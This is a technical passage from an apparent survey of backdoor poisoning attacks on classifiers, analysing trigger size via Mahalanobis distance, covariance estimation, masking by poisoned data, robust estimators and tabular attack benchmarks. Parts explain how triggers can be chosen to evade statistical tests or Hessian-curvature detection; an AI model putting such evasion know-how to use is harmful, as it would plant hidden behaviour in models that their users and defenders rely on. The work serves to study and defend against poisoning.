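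Longer triggers led to fewer errors on both clean and triggered inputs. The error on triggered inputs also depended strongly on the trigger's angle and was lowest at 90 degrees, the direction of least variance. A trigger of length 3 has m = 4.2 in this direction and m = 1.7 along the line between the means.

The simulation doesn't show that variance is the cause, because the low-variance direction is also perpendicular to the line between the class means. A trigger of length 5 that points from class 0 towards class 1 moves inputs of class 0 to around (−2, 0), close to the centre of class 1, while their label remains 0. This conflict between position and label would arise whatever the variance. The upper bound doesn't cover this case, because it requires a trigger of length at least 24 at 0 degrees and 17 at 45 degrees, and the longest in the simulation was 5. A third feature with high variance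 and equal class means would have separated the two explanations.

### Strength in training and strength at test time

The bounds of Wang and colleagues apply to many learners but leave wide gaps. Flynn and colleagues calculate how one family of learners behaves. Their model has two Gaussian classes, centred at +μ and −μ, each with covariance C. The attacker takes a share φ of the training set, all from class −1, adds the trigger αv to these samples, and changes their labels to +1. The victim trains a linear classifier, which assigns an input x to class +1 if the score θᵀx is positive. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², where λ is the strength of the penalty, not an eigenvalue. The number of features grows in proportion to the number of samples, so the estimate of θ always contains some noise.

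A trigger of length α_test in the direction v raises an input's score by α_test vᵀθ. The attack works on an input of class −1 if this increase outweighs its original, usually negative, score. For the squared loss, the average value of vᵀθ is approximately

h = τφg(1 + 2τ(1 − φ)q)α / [1 + τq + τφg(1 + τ(1 − φ)q)α²],

where

g = vᵀ(λI + τC)⁻¹v and q = μᵀ(λI + τC)⁻¹μ.

The number τ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on C, λ and the number of samples per feature, but not on the trigger. The formula assumes that the trigger's direction is nearly unrelated to μ. Flynn and colleagues argue that this holds for most directions when there are many features, and for typical triggers such as a small patch in a corner.

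As the training strength α increases, h rises to a peak and then falls, because α appears once in the numerator and squared in the denominator. The squared loss is low when each poisoned sample scores near +1. With a long trigger, a small weight along v produces that score, and the penalty on ‖θ‖² keeps the weight small. With the logistic loss, the usual choice for classification, a poisoned sample with a long trigger is so easy to classify that it has almost no further influence on training. Flynn and colleagues prove that h under the logistic loss eventually falls at least as fast as (ln α)/α.

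This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who find that larger triggers are better. But their theory uses the same trigger in training and at test time, so lengthening one lengthens the other. Flynn and colleagues vary only the training trigger. They fix the test trigger because an attacker may be limited to, say, a sticker of a certain size on a stop sign. Their formula gives both patterns. The table uses λ = 0.1, τ = 0.7, φ = 0.05 and q = 1, and a direction in which the data have variance 0.1.

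| Length of training trigger | Rise in score from a test trigger of length 1 | Rise in score from a test trigger as long as the training trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2.2 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.33 |

With a fixed test trigger, the response peaks when the training trigger has a length of about 2.2, and a training trigger of length 5 works no better than one of length 1. When the test trigger matches the training trigger, the response keeps rising with length towards a limit of 1.4.

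Poisoning more samples has a similar effect. It increases h when the training trigger is weak but reduces h when the trigger is strong enough.

### Why clean accuracy rises

Flynn and colleagues also prove that a stronger training trigger makes the model align better with μ, the direction that separates the clean classes. A poisoned sample with a very weak trigger is effectively a mislabelled sample, so it pulls θ away from μ. A stronger trigger lets the model fit the sample with a weight along v, which does less damage to the weight along μ.

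Better alignment would not improve accuracy if the model had unlimited data. Accuracy depends on θᵀμ divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and without noise in θ, both would grow in proportion. With limited data, part of the standard deviation comes from noise that does not grow with θᵀμ, so a larger θᵀμ means fewer errors. Using the means and covariance of two classes of CIFAR-10 images, Flynn and colleagues calculate that about 20 percent of the variance of the scores comes from this noise and nearly all the rest comes from the direction of μ. The bounds on clean risk in Wang and colleagues also fall as the trigger gets longer, so the two theories agree on this point.

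### Checks on images

Flynn and colleagues tested these predictions on the aeroplane and car pictures in CIFAR-10, with about 9,600 images for training and 2,400 for testing. They poisoned 5 percent, using a 2-by-2-pixel patch in the top-left corner as the trigger. They scaled pixels from 0 to 1 and kept the test trigger's length at 0.5, while varying the training trigger's length over 20 values between 0 and 1.5. They averaged the results over 25 runs.

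For logistic regression, clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger, and the attack success rate peaked and then declined. Artificial Gaussian data with the same means and covariance gave nearly the same curves as the real pictures, and both were close to the theory. Since real pictures are far from Gaussian, this match suggests that a linear classifier depends on little beyond their means and covariance in this task. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network to which the theory doesn't apply, showed the same two patterns.

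To test the effect of direction, they trained ResNet-18 with triggers along 20 eigenvectors of the within-class covariance, chosen to span the full range of eigenvalues. Every trigger had an l_2 length of 0.5 in training and at test time. The attack worked best along the low-variance directions. This is better evidence than the two-dimensional simulation because it compares many directions with widely different variances. But with l_2 length fixed, the triggers along low-variance directions also had the largest Mahalanobis sizes, so the experiment can't show whether they would still work best if all the triggers had equal Mahalanobis sizes.

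### How the budget changes the ranking

The squared-loss formula can answer that question for linear models. What follows is a deduction from it, and not a result that Flynn and colleagues state. Suppose the training and test triggers are the same, δ = αv. The rise in score is then αh, and multiplying the formula for h by α gives

αh = τφ(1 + 2τ(1 − φ)q)s / [1 + τq + τφ(1 + τ(1 − φ)q)s], with s = α²g.

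The trigger's length and direction now appear only in s, and αh increases with s. Taking τ out of the matrix in g gives

s = (1/τ) δᵀ(C + (λ/τ)I)⁻¹δ.

Apart from the factor 1/τ, this is the square of a regularised Mahalanobis size, with c = λ/τ. So a linear model trained with this penalty responds to triggers in the order of their regularised Mahalanobis sizes, and the training procedure sets c. The stronger the penalty, the closer this order is to the order by l_2 norm. Shrinkage, a common way to stabilise an estimated covariance matrix, changes the measure much as the penalty does.

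Along an eigenvector with variance σ², s = α²/(λ + τσ²). At equal l_2 length, s is larger when σ² is smaller, which is the result that Flynn and colleagues prove. At equal Mahalanobis size, α² = m²σ², and therefore

s = m²σ²/(λ + τσ²),

which is larger when σ² is larger. The next table compares the two budgets, again with λ = 0.1, τ = 0.7, φ = 0.05 and q = 1. The variances, 0.1 and 1.9, are those along the two eigenvectors in the height and arm-span example.

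| Budget | Variance along trigger | l_2 length | Mahalanobis size | s = α²g | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal l_2 length | 0.1 | 1 | 3.16 | 5.9 | 0.23 |
| Equal l_2 length | 1.9 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Equal Mahalanobis size | 0.1 | 0.95 | 3 | 5.3 | 0.22 |
| Equal Mahalanobis size | 1.9 | 4.14 | 3 | 12.0 | 0.41 |

The model responds about seven times as strongly to the low-variance trigger when the two triggers have equal l_2 lengths, but nearly twice as strongly to the high-variance trigger when they have equal Mahalanobis sizes. These values of λ and τ are realistic for a small dataset. They fit one with about 2.2 samples per feature, where half the eigenvalues are 0.1 and half are 1.9.

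The reversal comes from the penalty. Two triggers with the same m are equally far from the clean data in standard deviations, but the one along the low-variance direction is shorter, so the model needs a larger weight to respond to it, which the penalty discourages. Without the penalty, s would be m²/τ in every direction, so triggers of equal Mahalanobis size would be equally effective. A stronger penalty weakens low-variance triggers most. If λ rises from 0.1 to 1 while τ stays at 0.7, g falls from 5.9 to 0.93 along the low-variance direction, but only from 0.70 to 0.43 along the other.

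The penalty also limits the response to a trigger in a direction with no variance. There s = α²/λ, so the response shrinks toward zero as the trigger gets shorter, even though the trigger's Mahalanobis size stays infinite. In Wang and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, a trigger of any length suffices, because they assume the learner adapts fully to the poisoned data.

Low-variance directions are therefore the most dangerous when the attacker's constraint is l_2 length, such as the brightness of a patch. An attacker who has to evade a statistical test is constrained by something closer to m, because m determines how easily the test detects a fixed trigger in Gaussian data. Against a linear model with a penalty, that attacker would do better with a high-variance direction, if a longer trigger is otherwise acceptable. In the table, the more effective trigger of size 3 is more than four times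 as long as the other, and might be obvious to anyone looking at the inputs.

The deduction concerns the average rise in score. The attack success rate also depends on how widely scores vary, and a small part of that variation depends on the trigger in a way that s does not capture. That part is less than half a percent of the variance in the CIFAR-10 calculation by Flynn and colleagues. It is less certain whether deep networks behave the same way. Flynn and colleagues did not test this directly by running ResNet-18 with triggers of equal Mahalanobis size.

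### An effective poison with little curvature

If a linear model responds to a trigger, its output has the same nonzero slope along v at every input. Nonlinear models can respond strongly to a trigger and still be nearly flat around the triggered inputs. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) shows how this happens in kernel ridge regression, which predicts an input's label from its similarity to each training input and serves as a simplified model of very wide neural networks.

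Suppose the training set of n samples contains N nearly identical poisoned samples at a point ζ, all with label y. If these dominate the prediction at a triggered test input x₀, they change the output by

Δf = k(x₀, ζ) y N / (nλ + k(ζ, ζ)N),

where k measures similarity. The change grows in proportion to N at first and then levels off. Granziol compares it with the squared slope of the output at x₀, which determines the main poison-related term in the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. A defender can calculate this matrix and look for a direction in which the loss curves unusually sharply. For a kernel that falls off like a Gaussian with width ℓ, the squared slope is

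(r²/ℓ⁴)(Δf)²,

where r is the distance from x₀ to ζ.

If r is much smaller than ℓ, the triggered input sits near the top of a broad hump, where the output is high but almost level. With ℓ = 1, moving x₀ from a distance of 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the squared slope a hundredfold for a given Δf, while the similarity k only rises from 0.995 to 0.99995. The poison therefore remains effective while its signature in the curvature disappears. This doesn't happen with a linear kernel, because a strong response always comes with a comparable slope.

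Granziol found such a gap in experiments with 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the attack success rate rose with the poisoned share before the leading eigenvector of the input Hessian began to resemble the trigger. Some evidence also suggests that triggered inputs are close together, as the theory requires. When 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training data was poisoned, triggered pictures from the other nine classes were only 20 to 30 percent as far from the target class in the network's last hidden layer as clean pictures from the same classes.

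The curvature signature also does not track how easily people can see the trigger. A slight warping of the image, which is hard to see, left a grid pattern in the leading eigenvector even with only 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, and Granziol notes that it seemed easier to find from the curvature than a more visible patch. In some CIFAR-10 runs, the trigger appeared most clearly in the second or third eigenvector, so a defender who checked only the first could miss it.

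The theory shows that curvature can vanish at the triggered inputs, though not everywhere. If removing a trigger of length ‖δ‖ changes the output by Δ, the slope is at least Δ/‖δ‖ somewhere between the clean and the triggered input. A short trigger with a strong effect therefore requires a steep slope somewhere, but a defender who does not know the trigger may not know where to look.

Granziol also tests a defence that penalises the slope of the loss with respect to the input. For linear regression this is equivalent to increasing λ, which weakens low-variance triggers most in the formula of Flynn and colleagues. In deep networks the penalty reduced accuracy, and its protection depended on how long training lasted. With 2 percent of the data poisoned and a strong penalty, the attack success rate was 7 percent and clean accuracy was 75 percent after 90 passes through the training data. After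 450 passes, clean accuracy had risen to 79 percent and the attack success rate to 71 percent.

In this work, detectability refers only to what can be detected from the curvature of the trained model. The Mahalanobis size m of a trigger is a property of the data, so a poison that can't be detected from the curvature can still have a large m, and a test on the training samples may find it.

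## Estimating the covariance from limited or poisoned data

So far we have assumed that the covariance Σ is known. In practice we have to estimate it from n samples, usually with the sample covariance S. This matrix can be close to Σ even when its inverse, which the Mahalanobis size uses, is far from Σ⁻¹.

Along an eigenvector with variance λ, a perturbation of length 1 has m² = 1/λ, and a small error in λ changes m² by about that error divided by λ². If we underestimate the variance along each eigenvector in the height and arm-span example by 0.05, m² rises from 0.53 to 0.54 along (1, 1) but doubles from 10 to 20 along (1, −1). The Mahalanobis size is therefore most sensitive to estimation error in the low-variance directions, which are the reason for using it instead of an l_2 norm.

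### Too few samples

Let ν be the degrees of freedom, which is n − 1 when we also estimate the mean. For Gaussian data, S⁻¹ has an inverse-Wishart distribution, with average

ν/(ν − d − 1) · Σ⁻¹.

With 50 features and 100 degrees of freedom, the factor is 100/49, so squared sizes roughly double. If there are at least as many features as samples, S has no inverse, because n samples vary in at most n − 1 directions and the sample variance in every other direction is zero.

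The bias is the same in every direction, so we can divide it out. For a perturbation fixed in advance, the corrected m² in this example has a standard error of about 21 percent, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

Tests on single points need a different cut-off when the covariance is estimated. Guillot, Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection*, show that the estimated squared distance D² follows a scaled F distribution instead of a chi-squared one. With 50 features and 101 samples, the usual 5 percent chi-squared cut-off flags about 91 percent of new clean inputs. This problem is hard to notice from the samples used to compute S, because their squared distances average 49.5, almost exactly the expected 50. Correcting the cut-off restores the false alarm rate but not the lost power. For large d, the m² needed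 for a 50 percent chance of detection with D² rises by a factor of 1/√(1 − d/n), which is 1.4 at d/n = 0.5 and 3.2 at d/n = 0.9.

The error is much larger for a direction chosen using S. Suppose the true covariance is I, so every direction has variance 1. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, for large n and d, the eigenvalues of S spread between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))².

| d/n | Lowest variance in S | Highest variance in S | Apparent size of a unit perturbation along the lowest eigenvector |
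|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 2.91 | 3.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 3.80 | 19.5 |

At two samples per feature, a perturbation of true size 1 along the lowest eigenvector of S seems to have size 3.4. That eigenvector is the direction in which this sample varied least, so its eigenvalue is low partly by chance. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, show that for other covariances, too, the largest sample eigenvalues are too large on average and the smallest too small. They compare estimating a covariance matrix from 200 observations of 100 variables to estimating the variance of one variable from two observations.

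Whitening extends the table to Gaussian data with any covariance Σ, so the last column gives the largest factor by which S can overstate a Mahalanobis size. Keeping that factor below 1.1 takes about 120 samples per feature, or 370,000 CIFAR-10-sized images. A precaution that needs less data is to choose the perturbation's direction with one half of the data and measure its size with the other, so that the perturbation is fixed before it is measured.

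### Shrinkage and the regularised size

Ledoit and Wolf's remedy pulls the sample eigenvalues towards their average. Their estimate is

Σ̂ = (1 − ρ)S + ρv̄I,

where v̄ is the average variance, the trace of S divided by d. The weight that minimises the expected squared error in the entries of Σ̂ is

ρ = b²/(a² + b²).

Here b² is the expected squared error of S, and a² is the squared distance between Σ and v̄I. Both can be estimated from the data. The squared distance between S and v̄I estimates a² + b². Each centred sample x gives a crude covariance estimate, xxᵀ, and the scatter of these estimates around S is used to estimate b². The resulting covariance estimate is always invertible, even when d exceeds n.

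Taking out the factor 1 − ρ leaves S + cI, with

c = ρv̄/(1 − ρ) = v̄b²/a².

Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage is therefore a way of choosing c in the regularised Mahalanobis size. Since b² is roughly proportional to d/n, using ten times as many samples reduces c to about a tenth of its value. Two studies can therefore report different sizes for the same perturbation just because one had more data.

Shrinkage can also hide the low-variance directions. In a dataset with two samples per feature, where half the true eigenvalues are 0.1 and half are 1.9, the formula gives ρ = 0.38 and c = 0.62. Unit perturbations along low- and high-variance eigenvectors then have average sizes of about 1.5 and 0.9, compared with true sizes of 3.16 and 0.73. The bias-corrected sample inverse would give approximately the true size for both. Ledoit and Wolf choose ρ to minimise error in Σ, where mistaking a variance of 0.1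 for 0.4 adds little error, although it halves the Mahalanobis size. They note that if Σ has eigenvalues near zero and d/n is not negligible, their estimate is better conditioned than the true covariance, because the sample contains too little information to establish that the variables are nearly collinear.

The best estimate depends on its use. For reporting the size of a fixed perturbation, the corrected sample inverse is hard to improve on if n is well above d. For detection, the noise in S⁻¹ matters more, and some shrinkage usually helps.

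How much shrinkage helps depends on the direction of the perturbations. *Quadratic shrinkage for large covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2022) keeps the sample eigenvectors but shrinks the inverse eigenvalues with a nonlinear formula. *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T² in High Dimensions* (Robinson and Latimer, 2025) compares this method with Euclidean distance, the sample inverse, a tuned ridge and a new nonlinear formula. The task was to detect a shift in a single input, in simulations with 200 features and 300 reference samples. Across the paper's experiments, the new formula detected up to 50 percent more shifts than the leading alternatives at a false alarm rate of one in 10,000. Its advantage grew with the condition number of Σ when shifts were equally likely in every direction. When shifts tended to follow the high-variance directions of the data, the 2022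 formula performed about as well.

Robinson and Latimer also tested their method on 182 radio-signal strengths from a sensor network that detects people moving in a laboratory. With 200 reference samples, the version that assumed shifts in all directions did worse than several other methods, while the version that assumed shifts resembling the background did about as well as the best of them. An attacker can choose the direction of a shift, so a defender can't rely on either assumption.

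### Simpler remedies

A fixed ridge, S + cI with c chosen by hand, makes perturbation sizes comparable across sample sizes, but the effect of a given c depends on the units of the data. A value of 0.1 can be much larger than the low variances when pixels run from 0 to 1 and have almost no effect when they run from 0 to 255.

A diagonal matrix keeps only the d variances, which even a small sample estimates fairly well, but it gives up all correlation.

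Truncating the principal components keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest variances. A perturbation along a discarded direction gets size zero, even though its true size may be the largest. If we keep only the first component in the example, the sizes are 0.73 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), the reverse of the true order. The pseudoinverse, a common substitute when S has no inverse, also gives size zero to any direction in which the sample doesn't vary.

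A structural prior replaces most of the unknown covariances with an assumption, for example that a few common factors drive all the features. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) consider the inverse covariance of images too unstable to estimate, so in *Checkerboard* they assume that neighbouring pixels are similar. Such assumptions can help a great deal when they are right, but Ledoit and Wolf warn that assumptions made without prior knowledge are generally wrong, and that the resulting estimate may differ greatly from the true covariance.

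Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) tested several of these remedies with small samples in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*. They trained a language model to recognise the intent of a user's request from five examples per intent, and used Mahalanobis distance on its 768 internal features to spot requests with an unfamiliar intent. The table gives the area under the curve, averaged over 20 runs. ROSTD, SNIPS and CLINC150 are collections of user requests.

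| Dataset | Samples for covariance | S with pseudoinverse | Diagonal | Fixed shrinkage, ρ = 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ROSTD, all intents | 60 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

All three remedies beat the pseudoinverse by a wide margin on the smallest samples, and hardly differ from each other. But 15 or 60 samples are too few to estimate the correlations between 768 features well, so these results don't show that correlation is unimportant. Shrinkage repaired most of the damage from a bad inverse, but it couldn't supply the information missing from the small samples. When Talur and colleagues computed the covariance for ROSTD from about 30,000 samples but still trained the model on five examples per intent, the area rose to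 0.99.

In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) detected defects in photographs of industrial products much better when they accounted for correlation between features. They measured how far each photograph's features, taken from an image network, lay from the average for flawless products. At the network's best layer, the area under the curve was 0.83 for Euclidean distance, 0.85 after rescaling each feature and 0.97 for Mahalanobis distance with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

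In the same experiment, discarding the components that accounted for the last 1 percent of the variance lowered the area from 0.97 to 0.93, while keeping only those components gave 0.96, so they do help to detect anomalies. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) explains that someone might still discard them because they are nearly useless for classification. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the first 9 of 512 components classified images as accurately as all of them, 94.1 percent, while the other 503 reached only 20.5 percent.

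Even with shrinkage, a distance that ranks samples well may not give a usable cut-off. Rippel and colleagues set a chi-squared cut-off for a false alarm rate of 0.3 percent. On their smallest network, the actual rate was 99.8 percent, and it fell to 13.5 percent when they added altered copies of the images to the training set. On a larger network it was still 45 percent. Some of the excess may come from features that aren't Gaussian. It is safer to set the cut-off on clean samples that weren't used to estimate the covariance.

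### Masking

More data doesn't help if some of it is poisoned. Suppose a share e of the samples carries the trigger δ, independently of their other features. The mean of the mixture moves by eδ, and its covariance becomes

Σ + e(1 − e)δδᵀ.

The extra term is variance along δ, which the trigger itself creates by being present in some samples and absent from others. Inverting this matrix with the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the squared size that the defender measures:

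m²/(1 + e(1 − e)m²).

If a share e of the samples carries the same added trigger and the covariance is estimated from all the samples, the trigger's squared Mahalanobis distance cannot exceed 1/(e(1 − e)), however large the trigger is. At a poisoned share of 5 percent, this limit is about 21, so the measured distance never exceeds 4.6.

| True m | Measured, 1% poisoned | Measured, 5% poisoned | Measured, 20% poisoned |
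|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

Masking is strongest for a trigger in a direction where clean data have no variance. Its Mahalanobis size is infinite under the clean covariance, but 4.6 under the covariance of a training set with 5 percent poison, regardless of how bright the trigger is.

The loss is worst for a defender who tests each sample's distance from the mean. When 5 percent of the data is poisoned, the trigger can raise a sample's average D² by at most about 19. With two features, that is well above the test's 5 percent cut-off of 6, but with more than about 65 features, it is too little to give a 50 percent chance of detection. A defender who knows δ loses almost nothing, because the poison only multiplies the weights Σ⁻¹δ by a constant. The weighted sum ranks the samples exactly as before, and only its cut-off needs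 adjusting.

*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) shows masking, in which outliers distort the covariance estimate enough to hide themselves, in chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. Using two of the measurements, ordinary Mahalanobis distances identified three mild outliers, while distances from a robust covariance estimate identified eight. The outliers also made the ordinary estimate of the correlation between the two measurements −0.37, compared with a robust estimate of 0.10. With all 13 measurements, seven wines stood out clearly in the robust analysis, but the ordinary analysis flagged none of them.

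### Which samples to use

Estimating one covariance from the whole training set uses the most samples. But in data with several classes, as *MMDCP* (2025) points out, the ordinary distance then measures deviation from the centre of the whole mixture instead of the centre of any class. Computing a covariance for each class avoids this but leaves fewer samples for each estimate. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 3,072 features. For Gaussian data with these dimensions, the sample covariance could overstate a Mahalanobis size by a factor of up to 1.3 using all the images and up to 4.6 using one class. *MMDCP* measures distances to class centres but estimates only the variances within each class, so it ignores correlations between features. If the classes vary in similar ways, a compromise is to subtract each class's mean from its samples and estimate a single covariance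 from all of them.

Estimating a separate covariance for each class also concentrates the poison. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to 500 non-aeroplane images in CIFAR-10 and relabels them as aeroplanes. These images make up 1 percent of the training set but 9 percent of the aeroplane class, so the trigger's largest possible Mahalanobis size falls from 10 with the covariance of the whole training set to 3.5 with the covariance of the aeroplane class.

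Estimating Σ from benign samples alone removes masking, but it requires a set of samples that the attacker couldn't have altered. Such a set is often small, so the estimate again suffers from small-sample error. The set must also resemble the data on which the defender will use the estimate, or ordinary changes in the data will look like attacks.

### Robust estimators

Without a trusted set, a defender can use an estimate that a minority of bad samples cannot control. The best-known example is the minimum covariance determinant, which searches for the h samples, at least half of the total, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so this subset fills the least volume. Distant outliers would increase the volume, so the search leaves them out.

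Checking every subset is impossible for all but tiny datasets. Hubert and colleagues describe the approximation that most software uses, FastMCD:

1. Draw d + 1 samples at random and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Measure the Mahalanobis distance of every sample in the dataset from that mean, and keep the h closest.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of those h samples, measure all the distances again, and keep the new h closest. The determinant never rises when this step is repeated.
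4. Do this from many random starts, with two repetitions each, and continue with the ten best until the determinant stops falling.
5. Take the subset with the lowest determinant and scale up its covariance, which is too small because the subset leaves out the tails of the clean data.
6. Discard samples beyond a chi-squared cut-off, and compute the final mean and covariance from all the others.

The last step recovers much of the information discarded by the search. With two features and h set to half the data, the variances from step 5 are as noisy as those of an ordinary covariance computed from 6 percent as many samples. The last step raises that figure to 45.5 percent, and with ten features it raises the figure from 20.5 to 82 percent.

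The breakdown value is the smallest share of samples that an attacker must replace to drive the estimate's largest eigenvalue to infinity or its smallest to zero. For the minimum covariance determinant, it is the smaller of n − h + 1 and h − d, divided by n, if the clean data have no exact linear relations. With d = 100 features and n = 500 samples, keeping h = 300 samples gives the highest value, 40 percent. Keeping three quarters of the samples lowers it to 25 percent but makes the estimate less noisy. According to *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008), 50 percent is the limit for any estimator that, like this one, adjusts correctly to every linear change of coordinates.

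The method needs more than 2d samples, and Hubert and colleagues recommend more than 5d. Its random starts are also less likely to avoid poison as the number of features grows. At 5 percent poison, a random start of d + 1 samples contains no poison 49 percent of the time with 13 features, but about once in 180 tries with 100 features. A deterministic version replaces the random starts with six rough robust estimates. For data with more features than samples, a regularised version minimises the determinant of a weighted average of the subset's covariance and a fixed target matrix, which may be I. Hubert and colleagues report that it works well in simulations with 1,000 features, though one must again choose how much to regularise.

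Guillot and colleagues compared the sample covariance with the minimum covariance determinant, with OGK, which starts from robust covariances for each pair of features, and with their own median-based estimators. They replaced a growing share of Gaussian data with various kinds of outliers. Outliers shifted by a fixed vector most resemble a trigger. With these outliers, the sample covariance deteriorated badly even at moderate contamination, while the robust estimates stayed stable. But even the smallest shift was very large, with a Mahalanobis size of about 26 for ten features. When the outliers formed a tight cluster near the centre of the clean data, the minimum covariance determinant and OGK also deteriorated. A compact cluster lowers the determinant, so the minimum covariance determinant search may keep the outliers and discard clean samples.

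The minimum covariance determinant can also be unreliable when variables are strongly correlated. Guillot and colleagues tested the methods on 38 server measurements, many of them nearly redundant. Where the covariance was close to singular, the determinant became extremely sensitive to the choice of subset. On two of the three machines shown, the minimum covariance determinant missed markedly more anomalies than the median-based methods.

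A high breakdown value doesn't prevent masking by subtle triggers. The search can exclude only samples that are individually far from the rest, and with many features a triggered sample may not be far away. With 3,072 features, a trigger of size 5 adds 25 to a D² whose standard deviation is already 78. Even if the defender measured distances with the true Σ, a cutoff that kept the closest half of the clean samples would also keep about 37 percent of the triggered ones. Catching such a trigger requires combining evidence across samples, for instance by looking for directions with too much variance. SPECTRE reduces a network's internal features to a few leading directions and then applies robust covariance estimation to them. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) uses SPECTRE as a filter.

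## Experiments on tabular data: attacks ranked by each measure

Tabular data is useful for comparing the two measures because its features have different units, depend strongly on one another and often have hard limits. COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, records both a person's age and an age category. In one test, He and colleagues found that an attack had changed a man's age from 80 to 18 and his prior offences from 0 to 38, but left him in the category "greater than 45". Changing the category too would have made the record more consistent, but it would also have increased the l_2 norm of the change. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) argues that similarity measures designed for images don't transfer to tables, and introduces AURORA, a testing tool that adjusts the distance for the quality of the altered record.

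### A norm with feature weights

In 2019, Ballet and colleagues built LowProFool, an attack that looks for a change that is small in a norm they weighted by feature importance. They compared it on four credit datasets with DeepFool, an attack from image research that looks for the shortest change in l_2. On German Credit, LowProFool's changes had a larger average l_2 length than DeepFool's (0.344 against 0.21) but a smaller weighted norm (0.039 against 0.076). The same was true on the other three datasets.

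So the choice of measure can decide which attack appears to make the smaller perturbation. Each attack did best on the measure it was built to minimise, so these results don't show that the weighted norm is the better measure. The weights also ignore correlation between features. When He and colleagues later ran LowProFool on diabetes records, it raised one patient's glucose from 74 to 199 and lowered their insulin from 45 to 2.65, although the two normally rise together.

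### The 2024 study of imperceptibility

That later test was part of a study of five datasets: Adult (census records), German Credit, COMPAS, Diabetes and Breast Cancer. He and colleagues attacked a logistic regression, a linear support vector classifier and a small neural network on each. Two of the attacks, FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) and PGD (projected gradient descent), could change each feature by at most 0.3. DeepFool, C&W (named after Carlini and Wagner) and LowProFool searched for small changes without a fixed limit. They ran LowProFool only on the two purely numerical datasets, and left out C&W against the support vector classifier because the attack rarely succeeded there.

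The study reports four measures, averaged over the altered records. Proximity is the l_2 or l_inf norm, sparsity is the l_0 count, sensitivity is the sum of the changes measured in standard deviations, and deviation, by its printed formula, is the Mahalanobis size m.

There are 15 pairs of dataset and model. In 14 of them, l_2 and deviation rank the attacks in the same order. Ignoring ties, l_inf and deviation agree in only five. The exception for l_2 is the neural network on COMPAS:

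| Attack | l_2 | l_inf | Deviation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.519 | 0.300 | 0.057 | 2.69 |
| DeepFool | 0.464 | 0.320 | 0.086 | 1.89 |

DeepFool's changes are shorter than FGSM's but have a 50 percent larger deviation. This doesn't show that they run along lower-variance directions, because the reported deviations can't be Mahalanobis sizes. The Mahalanobis size m of a change is never smaller than the change in any one feature, measured in standard deviations. COMPAS has four numerical features, so a sensitivity of 2.69 means m must average at least 2.69/4 = 0.67 for FGSM. For DeepFool the minimum is 0.47. The reported deviations are 12 and 5 times smaller than these minimums.

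Multiplying by Σ instead of Σ⁻¹ would produce deviations of about the reported size. On Diabetes, FGSM changed nearly every feature of the logistic regression's inputs by 0.3, for an l_2 length of 0.78. If the reported sensitivity of 1.69 is an average per feature and not a sum, a typical standard deviation is 0.3/1.69 = 0.18. Multiplying 0.78 by 0.18 gives 0.14, the reported deviation. This is only a guess from the published figures, but if it is right, the deviation column ranks changes along high-variance directions as the largest, the reverse of the Mahalanobis ranking. Either way, the column's agreement with l_2 is little evidence about Mahalanobis distance.

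The study also compared successful and unsuccessful attacks. Among attacks without a fixed limit, the successful ones tended to have larger l_2 norms, deviations and sensitivities, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer any one of these measures as a predictor of the model's response.

### TabAttackBench

In their 2025 benchmark, He and colleagues extended the comparison to 11 datasets, eight of them purely numerical. They attacked a logistic regression, a neural network and two transformers, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, C&W and BIM, which applies FGSM in small steps. They used random Gaussian noise as a baseline.

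The benchmark replaces average deviation with the outlier rate, the share of altered records beyond a chi-squared cut-off. The cut-off increases with the number of columns after encoding. At the 5 percent level, it is 4.9 for Electricity (power prices, 14 columns), 6.4 for Higgs (particle collisions, 28 columns) and 11.4 for Adult (105 columns). The table gives ranges over the four models, except that the l_2 lengths for Electricity are for logistic regression alone.

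| Dataset | Attack | l_2 length | Outlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | FGSM, BIM, PGD | 0.64–4.42 | about 1.00 |
| Adult | DeepFool | 0.30–0.41 | 0.20–0.46 |
| Adult | C&W | 0.00–0.13 | 0.14–0.34 |
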